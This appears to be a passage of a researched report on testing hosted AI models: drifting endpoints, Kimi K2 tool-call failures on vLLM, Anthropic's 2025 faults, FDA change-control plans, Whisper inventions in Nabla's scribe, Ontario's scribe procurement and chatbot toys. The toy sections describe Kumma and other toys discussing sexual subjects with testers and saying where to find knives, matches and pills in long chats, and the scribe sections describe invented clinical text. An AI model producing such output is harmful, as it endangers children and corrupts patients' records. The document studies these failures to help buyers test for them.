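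Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (models as hosted by particular companies) from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. All served Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those the published weights produce at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one endpoint's answers were as far from those of the published weights as answers from a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have been. Coding questions and general instructions exposed more failures than Wikipedia text, so an integrator should test with prompts from its own work.

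A failed test doesn't show that a model has got worse. On coding problems, where the team could score the answers, MMD correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. A pass doesn't show that nothing has changed, either. Together AI, one of two hosts that disclosed an optimisation that could alter answers (in its case quantization), passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its three authors, co-founded Together AI, and states that nobody shared the results with any host before publication.

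### What later studies found

The figure of 11 in 31 describes a few Llama models in one summer, and hosts have since replaced both their models and much of their software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also questioned the test, after trying it on smaller models that a host had secretly quantized. It detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually close to 5 per cent, which a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would manage by chance. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because hosts run models on different software. It concluded that users can't fully trust such tests.

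How damaging that second finding is depends on what the tester wants to know. It would be unfair to accuse a host of cheating just because its software rounds numbers differently. But an integrator mainly wants to know whether its users still get answers like the ones it approved, and different software can change the answers.

More recent work has aimed to make monitoring cheaper. Some hosts report the probability that a model assigned to each token, and a request for a single token costs very little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) made such requests hourly to 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months, comparing each day's probabilities with those of the day before. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven companies, though these can't be confirmed without the hosts' records. All but three involved models with published weights, whose users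 might expect more stability. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details of the suspected changes, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

If a host doesn't report token probabilities, testers have to rely on the model's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model is nearly tied between possible next tokens, so that a tiny change in the model visibly alters how often each one appears. It reports catching subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives, and describes Gao and colleagues' method as too expensive for continuous use. Other tests require a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that checks how a hosted model's tokens rank among the probabilities that a local copy assigns, so customers can't use it if the model's weights are secret. The newest paper, *Is Your LLM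 Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), offers a low-cost test for firms that buy access through a reseller.

### The same weights on different hosts

Differences between hosts matter more when a model takes actions as well as writing text. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is good at calling tools, such as a database search. It writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. Many companies host the model because Moonshot publishes its weights. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot said that K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts and that users had no easy way to check. In response, Moonshot published a test that, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

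vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the gap can be. An engineer ran K2 on vLLM, widely used open-source software for serving models, and put it through Moonshot's test of about 4,000 requests:

| | Moonshot's service | K2 on vLLM, before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted tool calls | 1,286 | 248 |
| Calls with format errors | 0 | 30 |
| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 |
| Replies that ended without a tool call | 2,679 | 3,705 |

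Most of the missing calls produced no error message. In about 1,000 more cases, the model wrote ordinary text instead. A hospital assistant that failed this way could give a fluent answer about a drug without looking up the patient's allergies, and a monitor that counts only error messages would miss the failure.

The fault lay in how prompts and replies were processed, not in the weights. vLLM was leaving out a marker that K2 needs at the end of each prompt to tell it to begin its reply. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's template declares, and K2's template had not declared the option for this marker. vLLM also rewrote empty messages in a form that the template garbled, and it rejected some usable tool calls because their labels deviated slightly from the official format. Moonshot's service avoided the label problem by correcting old labels in the conversation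 before the model saw them.

After repairs on both sides, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007), but over 300 calls still had errors. Often the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. On Moonshot's servers, a component called the Enforcer prevents this mistake by restricting K2 to the tools on offer. The Enforcer masks the model's fault, as the Therac-20's protective circuits masked faults in that machine, but anyone who downloaded K2 got the weights without it.

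Moonshot sells its own hosting and benefits when rivals look unreliable, but anyone can rerun its test, and vLLM's engineer, who had no evident reason to embarrass vLLM, found a large gap. Moonshot has since broadened the test, as it explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many odd results came from wrong randomness settings, so the new version checks those first. It also includes long mathematical answers, because short benchmarks can hide the damage from quantization. The full test takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, which a hosting company can afford more easily than a small clinic can.

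### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a developer that hosts its own model can change the model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse between August and early September 2025. In its own unusually detailed account, the company says all three lay in its infrastructure and that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

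From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August in how it spread traffic among servers greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's hosting service the share never exceeded 0.18 per cent. Customers of the same model therefore had quite different experiences, and their reports contradicted one another.

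A wrong setting on 25 August caused some of Anthropic's servers to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The last fault dated from at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also masked a deeper error, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong results.

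Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. It gives several reasons why these missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may barely move. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints rose, but staff had no clear way to link them to a particular change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. It has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

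A customer's own tests might not have done much better at first. Of 250 test requests sent in mid-August, about two would have gone to the wrong servers, with a roughly 13 per cent chance that none would. Of 250 sent at the peak on 31 August, about 40 would have gone to the wrong servers.

These cases show the limits of version pinning, the usual advice. Many suppliers let a customer request a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a general name that always points to the newest one. This protects an integrator against planned retraining and gives it time to test the next version. But neither Anthropic's faults nor K2's involved a change to the weights, so pinning would not have prevented them. Tessa's trouble also came from a feature the supplier had added. Pinning would help more if it also covered the serving software, the settings and the filter, or if suppliers at least gave each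 combination its own version number. A pin also lasts only until the supplier retires that version or withdraws access.

### The FDA's plan for changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices face the opposite problem, since regulators expect a device to stay as it was when they approved it. In the United States, a maker generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This slows updates to software meant to improve with new data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain changes in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan".

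The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents:

- A description of modifications says which specific changes the maker plans and how the device should perform after them.
- A modification protocol says how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
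- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it keeps to the plan. The FDA may require the maker to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended after a change. When a competitor seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device, the law requires it to use the version from before any changes under the plan, so a series of small updates can't change the standard for comparison unnoticed. The guidance is not binding, and the August 2025 version keeps the same three elements.

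The plan suits a maker that trains its own model or keeps a fixed copy of somebody else's. It suits a hosted model poorly, because the maker has to describe changes that another firm will choose. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's August 2024 draft guidance for devices in general calls for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The maker may also know nothing about how the supplier retrains the model. The FDA wants test cases that the model has never seen in training, and if the training data are secret, the maker can be reasonably sure of that only by using private, unpublished cases.

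With a pinned version, a maker could propose something narrower, such as moving from one dated version to its successor for the same task only after the successor passes a stated test. This seems close to what the guidance recommends, but the FDA might not find it specific enough. Without a pin, an unannounced update by the supplier could put the device outside its plan before the maker knew. The protocol is still worth copying for products the FDA never reviews. If NEDA and Cass had agreed on one, Cass would have had to show that its question-and-answer feature passed a test before users had access to it.

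### An acceptance test after an update

The invented clinic described earlier uses a hosted model to read patients' messages and mark the urgent ones. In the acceptance test, the model read 600 old messages, of which doctors had labelled 300 urgent and 300 not urgent. It missed 15 of the urgent ones, or 5 per cent. The clinic also saved ten of the model's answers to each of 25 messages, so that every night it could compare them with 250 new answers, using a test like Gao and colleagues'. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the clinic can expect three or four false alarms a year. It reruns the acceptance test after any alarm and after any update that the supplier announces.

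Before rerunning it, the clinic has to decide how many misses are too many. The pass marks below follow from ordinary probability, assuming that the accepted version misses 5 per cent of urgent cases:

| Urgent cases tested | Share missed if the update is worse | Reject at this many misses | Chance of rejecting an equally good model | Chance of catching the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 22 | 5% | 95% |
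| 50 | 20% | 6 | 4% | 95% |
| 12 | 20% | 3 | 2% | 44% |

The last row matters because only 12 of the clinic's 300 urgent messages come from younger women with chest pain. If the update misses a fifth of such patients, those 12 messages will more likely than not be too few for the clinic to notice. Its doctors therefore label 50 more messages of this kind from the archive. This labeling is the expensive part of the test, but they only have to do it once.

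Suppose the supplier now announces a new version and keeps the old one available for two months. The new version misses 17 of the 300 urgent messages, below the limit of 22. It marks about as many non-urgent messages as urgent as the old version did. The clinic has to check this too, because a model that marked every message as urgent would never miss a case. The clinic would have accepted the new version on these overall figures, but it fails because it misses 9 of the 50 chest-pain messages, where the limit is 6.

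Both versions were tested on the same messages, so the clinic can also compare their results message by message. Of the 50, the new version missed eight that the old one had caught, and caught one that the old one had missed. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this lopsided against the new one would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The clinic stays on the old version and describes the problem to the supplier. It doesn't send the messages themselves, because they would be useless for testing once the supplier had trained on them.

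The clinic should run each message several times, because the model may mark it urgent on one run and not on the next. Ten runs of one message still count as one patient, though. The clinic also has to send the test messages through the same host, filter and settings as its live traffic. If it tested the new version on the developer's own service and then used it through a cheaper host, it could have the same problem as the engineer who moved Kimi K2 to vLLM.

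## Speech recognition in hospital notes: a model used outside its stated limits

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a scribe from the company Nabla. Nabla had built it on Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. OpenAI had disclosed this publicly and advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla's product also deleted the recording, so a doctor who doubted a line in a note could check it only against memory.

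### Who tested what

OpenAI released Whisper and its weights in September 2022. In its announcement, it said it hoped developers would add voice interfaces to "a much wider set of applications". OpenAI was more cautious in the model card, which describes the model's uses and limits. In the card, which Hugging Face's *whisper-large-v3* page partly reproduces, OpenAI says it tested Whisper mainly on transcription and on translation into English. It recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges developers to test the model thoroughly in their own setting first. It also says the output may include text nobody spoke, and suggests this happens because the model predicts likely next words while it transcribes.

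How strictly this advice binds users depends on how they get the model. According to a statement in The Verge (2024), OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of its hosted service, while the model card for the downloadable version only recommends against them. The licence on that version permits any use. Microsoft also offers Whisper, and in its *openai-whisper-large* catalogue entry it says only that customers should use the model "with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital that read only that entry would have got a milder warning than OpenAI gave.

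The warning may not cover a scribe, since Nabla could say that its software only documents the visit and that the doctor makes the decisions. But the next doctor to read the note will base decisions on it, and may never have met the patient.

Nabla says it spent three years and $5 million collecting 7,000 hours of medical consultations, annotating them by hand, and using them to train its own version of Whisper, with changes meant to suppress invented text. The product then summarizes the transcript, and Nabla says this step has further safeguards.

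The hospitals' role is much less clear. The AP investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) counts 40 health systems among Nabla's customers, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, but describes no testing by any of them. Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note quickly, so the last check fell to doctors with other patients waiting. The company told the AP that this requirement could change.

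### What *Careless Whisper* measured

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the most detailed outside test of Whisper at the time. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. The 437 speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long and ten seconds on average.

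The researchers ran the clips through OpenAI's hosted Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The text Whisper invents tends to differ between runs, so the team looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. People then checked these clips by hand. One speaker had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with a roughly correct sentence, but one then added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other about dipping sticks in egg wash.

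The team confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. Because Whisper failed on some clips both times, this came to 312 faulty transcripts. The researchers judged 38 per cent of these harmful:

- 19 per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13 per cent contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8 per cent contained false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers for watching.

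Some transcripts fell into more than one group. "Harmful" describes the text and is not a claim that anybody was hurt. The 1.4 per cent is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that came out the same way twice.

Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of clips from the control group. Longer pauses seem to explain part of the gap. On average, 41 per cent of an aphasia clip contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 per cent of a control clip. The effect of pauses was statistically significant but modest. In the study's regression, going from 15 to 41 per cent silence raises the odds of invented text by slightly more than a quarter.

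In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, examined longer clips and services from six companies. They found invented text in at least 0.9 per cent of Whisper's transcripts and none in the other services' transcripts. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the transcripts date from October 2023.

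Mei and colleagues also explain why the usual accuracy figure hides such errors. Developers normally report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, extra and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient and doctor speak 1,500 words and the model adds a 12-word sentence about a drug the patient never took, the error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, less than if the model had misheard a few dozen "ums".

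In one case of invented text, a speaker described having had "a fairly serious strain of viral something", and Whisper added that the speaker took "hyperactivated antibiotics", which don't exist. A doctor would probably notice that, but if Whisper had added "amoxicillin" instead, it would have looked like an ordinary detail of the patient's history.

The two papers and the AP investigation are not three independent sources. Hilke Schellmann helped write all three, and the Pulitzer Center helped fund the first paper and the AP's work. The AP also quotes developers who found invented text far more often than the study did, in one case in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts, but it doesn't describe their recordings in enough detail to compare them with the study's.

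### What newer measurements show

The 1.4 per cent figure describes Whisper in the spring of 2023, and the model soon improved. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips whose transcripts had contained invented text that December, Whisper still invented text in only 12. In a random sample of 250 clips from the full set, they found one new case.

Later researchers have mostly tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is blank and any text is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took this approach, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites its result for the large-v3 version, which produced text for 40.3 per cent of the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin,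 Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88 per cent for the same version on a different set of sounds. Because the rate depends so much on the choice of sounds, neither figure measures how often a scribe will invent something during a consultation. But consultations do have stretches without speech, while the doctor listens to a chest or types.

The same research makes Nabla's claim to have largely fixed the problem more plausible. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate to 27.33 per cent by adjusting the model's internal signals, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent with no loss of accuracy on speech.

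Nabla's evidence that its model does not invent text is weaker than it looks. Four days after the AP story, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run the 187 clips through its model and that reviewers, in three passes, had found no inventions. Using outsiders' clips was a good idea, but Koenecke and colleagues had picked these because an early version of Whisper failed on them, and by December 2023 OpenAI's model already got 175 of them right. Even if the clips had been a random sample, finding no inventions in 187 would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1.6 per cent, which is higher than the rate the study had found in Whisper. The clips also contained interview answers rather than consultations.

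Scribes that don't use Whisper may also invent text. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, since five other companies' services had invented nothing on the 187 clips. But *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer models from other developers on recordings of noise, and two of them, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the recordings. The researchers chose the recordings and were presenting a rival model, which produced text for 4.5 per cent, so the comparison may favour it.

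Developers also train some models on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) gives Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as examples and warns that defects can spread this way. OpenAI itself trained large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed. The defect doesn't always carry over in full, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original Whisper on long recordings. Still, a hospital could get some of Whisper's errors from a product whose parts list doesn't mention Whisper.

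### Why Nabla deleted the recordings

Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the AP that the product erased the audio for "data safety reasons". Keeping recordings is a serious privacy risk because they capture far more than the notes do, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives, and things said before the doctor explained what was relevant. A hospital can't recall a leaked recording the way it can correct a wrong note. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let her child's health provider share the audio of a visit with outside companies. An Ontario hospital had a breach in September 2024 when an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and sent its notes to current and former staff.

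William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, disagreed, telling the AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Losing the original audio matters more with an AI scribe than with a human typist, because a typist who can't make out a word tends to leave a gap or a question mark, while Whisper may insert a fluent, made-up sentence. That sentence then appears in the summary in the same style as everything else, so readers of the note can't tell which statements came from the patient.

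Nabla could still test its model on the 7,000 hours of annotated audio it had collected. But measuring how the product performed in a particular clinic, with its own microphones, accents and background noise, required that clinic's recordings, which neither Nabla nor the hospital kept.

Hospitals have options between permanent storage and immediate deletion. A hospital could keep each recording on its own computers until the doctor signs the note, then delete it. With patients' consent, it could keep a small random sample for longer and have somebody compare them with the notes. Either arrangement carries some privacy risk, but much less than a vendor's archive of millions of visits.

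### How much a doctor's review has to catch

Koenecke and colleagues' rate applies to clips of about ten seconds, and a ten-minute consultation contains 60 of them. If each clip independently had a 1.4 per cent chance of containing invented text, more than half of such consultations would have some in their transcripts. This estimate is surely too pessimistic for a current scribe, because the models have improved and much of the transcript never reaches the note.

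Suppose instead that a doctor has 4,000 ten-minute consultations a year and wants no more than four notes with an invented statement to enter the records. The amount she has to catch depends heavily on the error rate:

| Draft notes with an invented statement | Number per year | Share she must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | None |
| 1% | 40 | 90% |
| 10% | 400 | 99% |

Without audio, she deletes anything absurd, such as a line thanking viewers, and relies on memory for the rest. If she catches 24 of the 40 errors in the middle row, the other 16 go into patients' records because they sound like things those patients might have said. The errors turn up about once a week, and as Uber's experience with its operators suggests, people are poor at watching for rare failures.

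With audio, she could click on a sentence in the note and hear the few seconds it came from. If she did this for three important statements in every note, such as a drug, a dose and an allergy, she might catch 12 of the remaining 16 and meet her target of four. At ten seconds each, these checks would take about 33 hours a year, compared with 667 hours to replay every consultation in full.

These catch rates are assumptions, and a clinic can measure its own only if it keeps a sample of its audio. Staff could compare 300 randomly chosen recordings with the draft notes, which would take about 50 hours of listening. If they found no inventions, the clinic could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its draft notes contained any. Staff would also find omissions, which the doctor's quick checks miss because the note has no sentence to click on.

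### How Ontario chose its scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the government selected 20 approved scribe vendors. Health-care providers have been able to buy from this list since April 2025. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew it up with advice from the health ministry and two health agencies. Providers may also buy scribes that are not on the list.

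Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Nine vendors' scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

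The errors had little effect on who won approval. Bidders could score up to 530 points and needed 371:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
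| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

No criterion had a minimum score. An average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could have passed only with full marks on every other criterion.

Supply Ontario rejects the Auditor General's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It says the scoring has to be read together with the mandatory requirements, which bidders had to meet before scoring began. That answer is weakened because nobody checked those requirements, and vendors only declared that they met them. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future, which matters more than changing the weights because a vendor can't make up for failing a minimum with points earned elsewhere.

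Two recordings are also a very small test. A scribe that invents something in one note out of ten would produce two clean notes 81 per cent of the time. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. Supply Ontario has said it will consider live demonstrations.

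It asked vendors to describe how they guard against bias but not to supply test results, so the province had no evidence of how well the scribes work with strong accents or impaired speech. Auditor General Shelley Spence had a personal reason to wonder about this, telling reporters that her own doctor had used a scribe at a visit when her voice was not quite normal (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

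The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of the errors in the audit, but Supply Ontario approved the vendors whose tools made them. 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that Crawford also said practitioners would always review the notes. The province's guidelines tell doctors to do this, but the province did not require the scribes to make doctors confirm that they had. More than 5,000 physicians take part in the programme, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* says there have been no reports of harm to patients. This is only mildly reassuring, since a doctor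 who treats a patient based on a false note may never learn that a scribe was the cause.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), a group of Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that the most significant problem was Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors said about themselves, rather than the finding the press concentrated on. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five had supplied no assessment of threats or privacy risks. Supply Ontario also took the vendors' word that they kept patients' data in Canada.

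The Auditor General doesn't say which speech models the vendors used, or whether the errors arose in the transcript or the summary. The products have probably changed since the audit. Participants in a C.D. Howe Institute (2026) discussion noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, and that buyers need to keep re-evaluating the tools.

### What buyers can ask for

The Auditor General points to England as a better model. In April 2025 NHS England told hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes whose makers had registered them with the national regulator as Class I medical devices. It also requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy. These rules make someone formally responsible for the finished product, whereas OpenAI's advice to developers did not. However, Class I is the lowest-risk class, and makers of most Class I devices certify their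 own compliance, so English buyers still rely partly on vendors' own claims.

Hospitals can do some of the checking cheaply. Two staff members could act out 50 scripted consultations in a real examination room, with long pauses, background noise and a range of accents, and compare the notes with the scripts. Staff could also leave the scribe running in the empty room for an hour. Any sentence in that transcript would be made up, and the recording would contain no confidential medical information.

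## AI toys: a general-purpose model, a safety filter and a small manufacturer

In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear, had discussed sexually explicit subjects with testers at length and had told them where to find knives and matches. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, made the bear. OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-4o, although it does not allow children under 13 to use its models. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group's annual toy safety report, gives the fullest account of the tests. The group also campaigns for stricter rules.

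### What PIRG tested

PIRG bought four toys that converse using a chatbot. Curio's Grok (unrelated to the AI model) is a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10. Kumma and a plastic robot called Robot MINI came with no stated age range. Robot MINI could not hold an internet connection, so PIRG fully tested only the other three. It set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting.

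The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature subjects early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour:

| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Mature subjects, short chats | Changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
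| Mature subjects, long chats | Kept to its limits | Forgot earlier exchanges, so long chats could not develop | Discussed many sexually explicit subjects |

In the long conversations, Kumma took up a sexual topic that the tester had mentioned, went into more and more detail, and introduced new topics of its own. Miko 3 remembered a few exchanges at most, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely to drift.

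Kumma's owners could also replace GPT-4o with another model through a web page. GPT-4o produced the sexually explicit conversations and the directions to knives and pills, while a model by the French developer Mistral produced the most detailed instructions for lighting a match. (Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* attributes the knives and pills to Mistral, contrary to PIRG's report.) Any safeguards FoloToy added therefore had to work with every model that owners could choose.

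PIRG's testers were adults, some of them persistent, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. They don't say how many conversations they had, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. But the bear introduced some of the worst material itself, and a child could start a conversation that drifted into such material without having a tester's vocabulary.

### How OpenAI and FoloToy responded

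Before the report came out, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe. It said it gives them some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its service for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toy makers are required to use the tools or actually use them.

The day after publication, OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off FoloToy's access to its models, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. The timing suggests that OpenAI learned of the problem from PIRG rather than from its own monitoring. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit.

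Two weeks later Kumma was back on sale. FoloToy said it had carried out "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules", as quoted in Bacon's *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (2025). AFP found that FoloToy's website now named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual practices from the earlier test, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025).

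FoloToy seems to have changed its model supplier and its safeguards at about the same time, so someone who can only talk to the bear can't tell which change improved its responses. If it was the new model, the safeguards could be as weak as before, and the earlier problems could return the next time FoloToy changes models.

### The retests of November 2026

A year later PIRG tested seven toys, including newer versions of cheap plush companions. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, eventually gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG found the same fault in its bunny in 2025.

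R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, told the California television station KERO that both toys at first treated the user as a child but later lost that context. According to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, the bunny began to lose it after about 20 minutes and the panda after 30 to 40, so both would have passed a ten-minute test. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a small child could continue where an older sibling had left off.

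The toys did worse on household dangers. *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, reports, citing PIRG's Maryland branch, that all seven toys, including Kumma, told testers where to find dangerous items. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) notes that one of them, the Ebloma ILY Yeti, generally kept to its limits on mature subjects but still suggested places to look for dangerous objects.

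This difference may come from what chatbots for adults block. Many of them block sexually explicit material, so a toy maker can buy a model or filter that already recognises it. But telling an adult where the kitchen knives are is ordinary and helpful, so developers of filters for adult products have little reason to block it.

### Four layers of protection

A toy like Kumma can have four layers of protection, which different firms build and which rest on different assumptions:

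| Layer | Who is responsible | Assumption that may fail in a toy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Model developer | The user is old enough to use the model |
| The supplier's moderation service | Model developer or host, but the toy maker may have to switch it on | A reply is either harmful to most people or harmless |
| The maker's instructions and filter | Toy maker | The model keeps following the instructions in a long chat |
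| Parental controls | Toy maker builds them, parent sets them | A parent knows about them and uses them |

Training teaches a model to refuse some requests and to answer others with care. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A moderation service is a separate safety filter that typically scores a message for categories such as violence or sexual content. The toy maker's software then determines how to act on the score.

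The maker's software sends the model written instructions along with the conversation, for example to act as a friendly bear talking to a five-year-old. Instructions of 150 words make up most of what the model reads in the first exchange, but about 5 per cent after 3,000 words of conversation. This may be one reason why the bunny and the panda lost track of the user's age. The maker can repeat the instructions at intervals or add a filter that checks each reply before the toy speaks.

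The safety filter may come from another supplier. Miko says on its website that one of its other toys runs on "GPT", and Murray and colleagues cite a Google case study that seems to imply that Google's Gemini model helps provide the guardrails for Miko products. Buying a filter from a second firm could reduce the mistakes that the filter and the model share, but it won't remove those that both firms make because they designed for adults.

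Parents were the last safeguard, but Kumma had few controls for them to use, not even an age setting. Miko has since added a switch that turns off the chatbot but keeps the preloaded games and stories available, KERO reports.

More companies can be involved than the table shows. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) describes products in which the brand owner chooses the chatbot's persona and memory settings while a hosting provider installs later updates. Whoever chose the panda's long memory also made it possible for a safety failure to continue after a restart.

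### How filters perform on risks to young people

*YouthSafe* (2025) tested whether widely used moderation models recognise risks specific to teenagers and young adults. The researchers assembled 12,449 snippets of conversation and labelled them with 78 types of risk, including grooming, confusion about identity, and emotional overreliance on the chatbot. The existing filters substantially underperformed, and often missed exchanges that were harmful to a young person only in context. The researchers then built a new filter, which did significantly better. Because they designed both the test and the new filter, others need to repeat the comparison. However, one would expect the faults they found in the older filters, since those products were made for a general audience.

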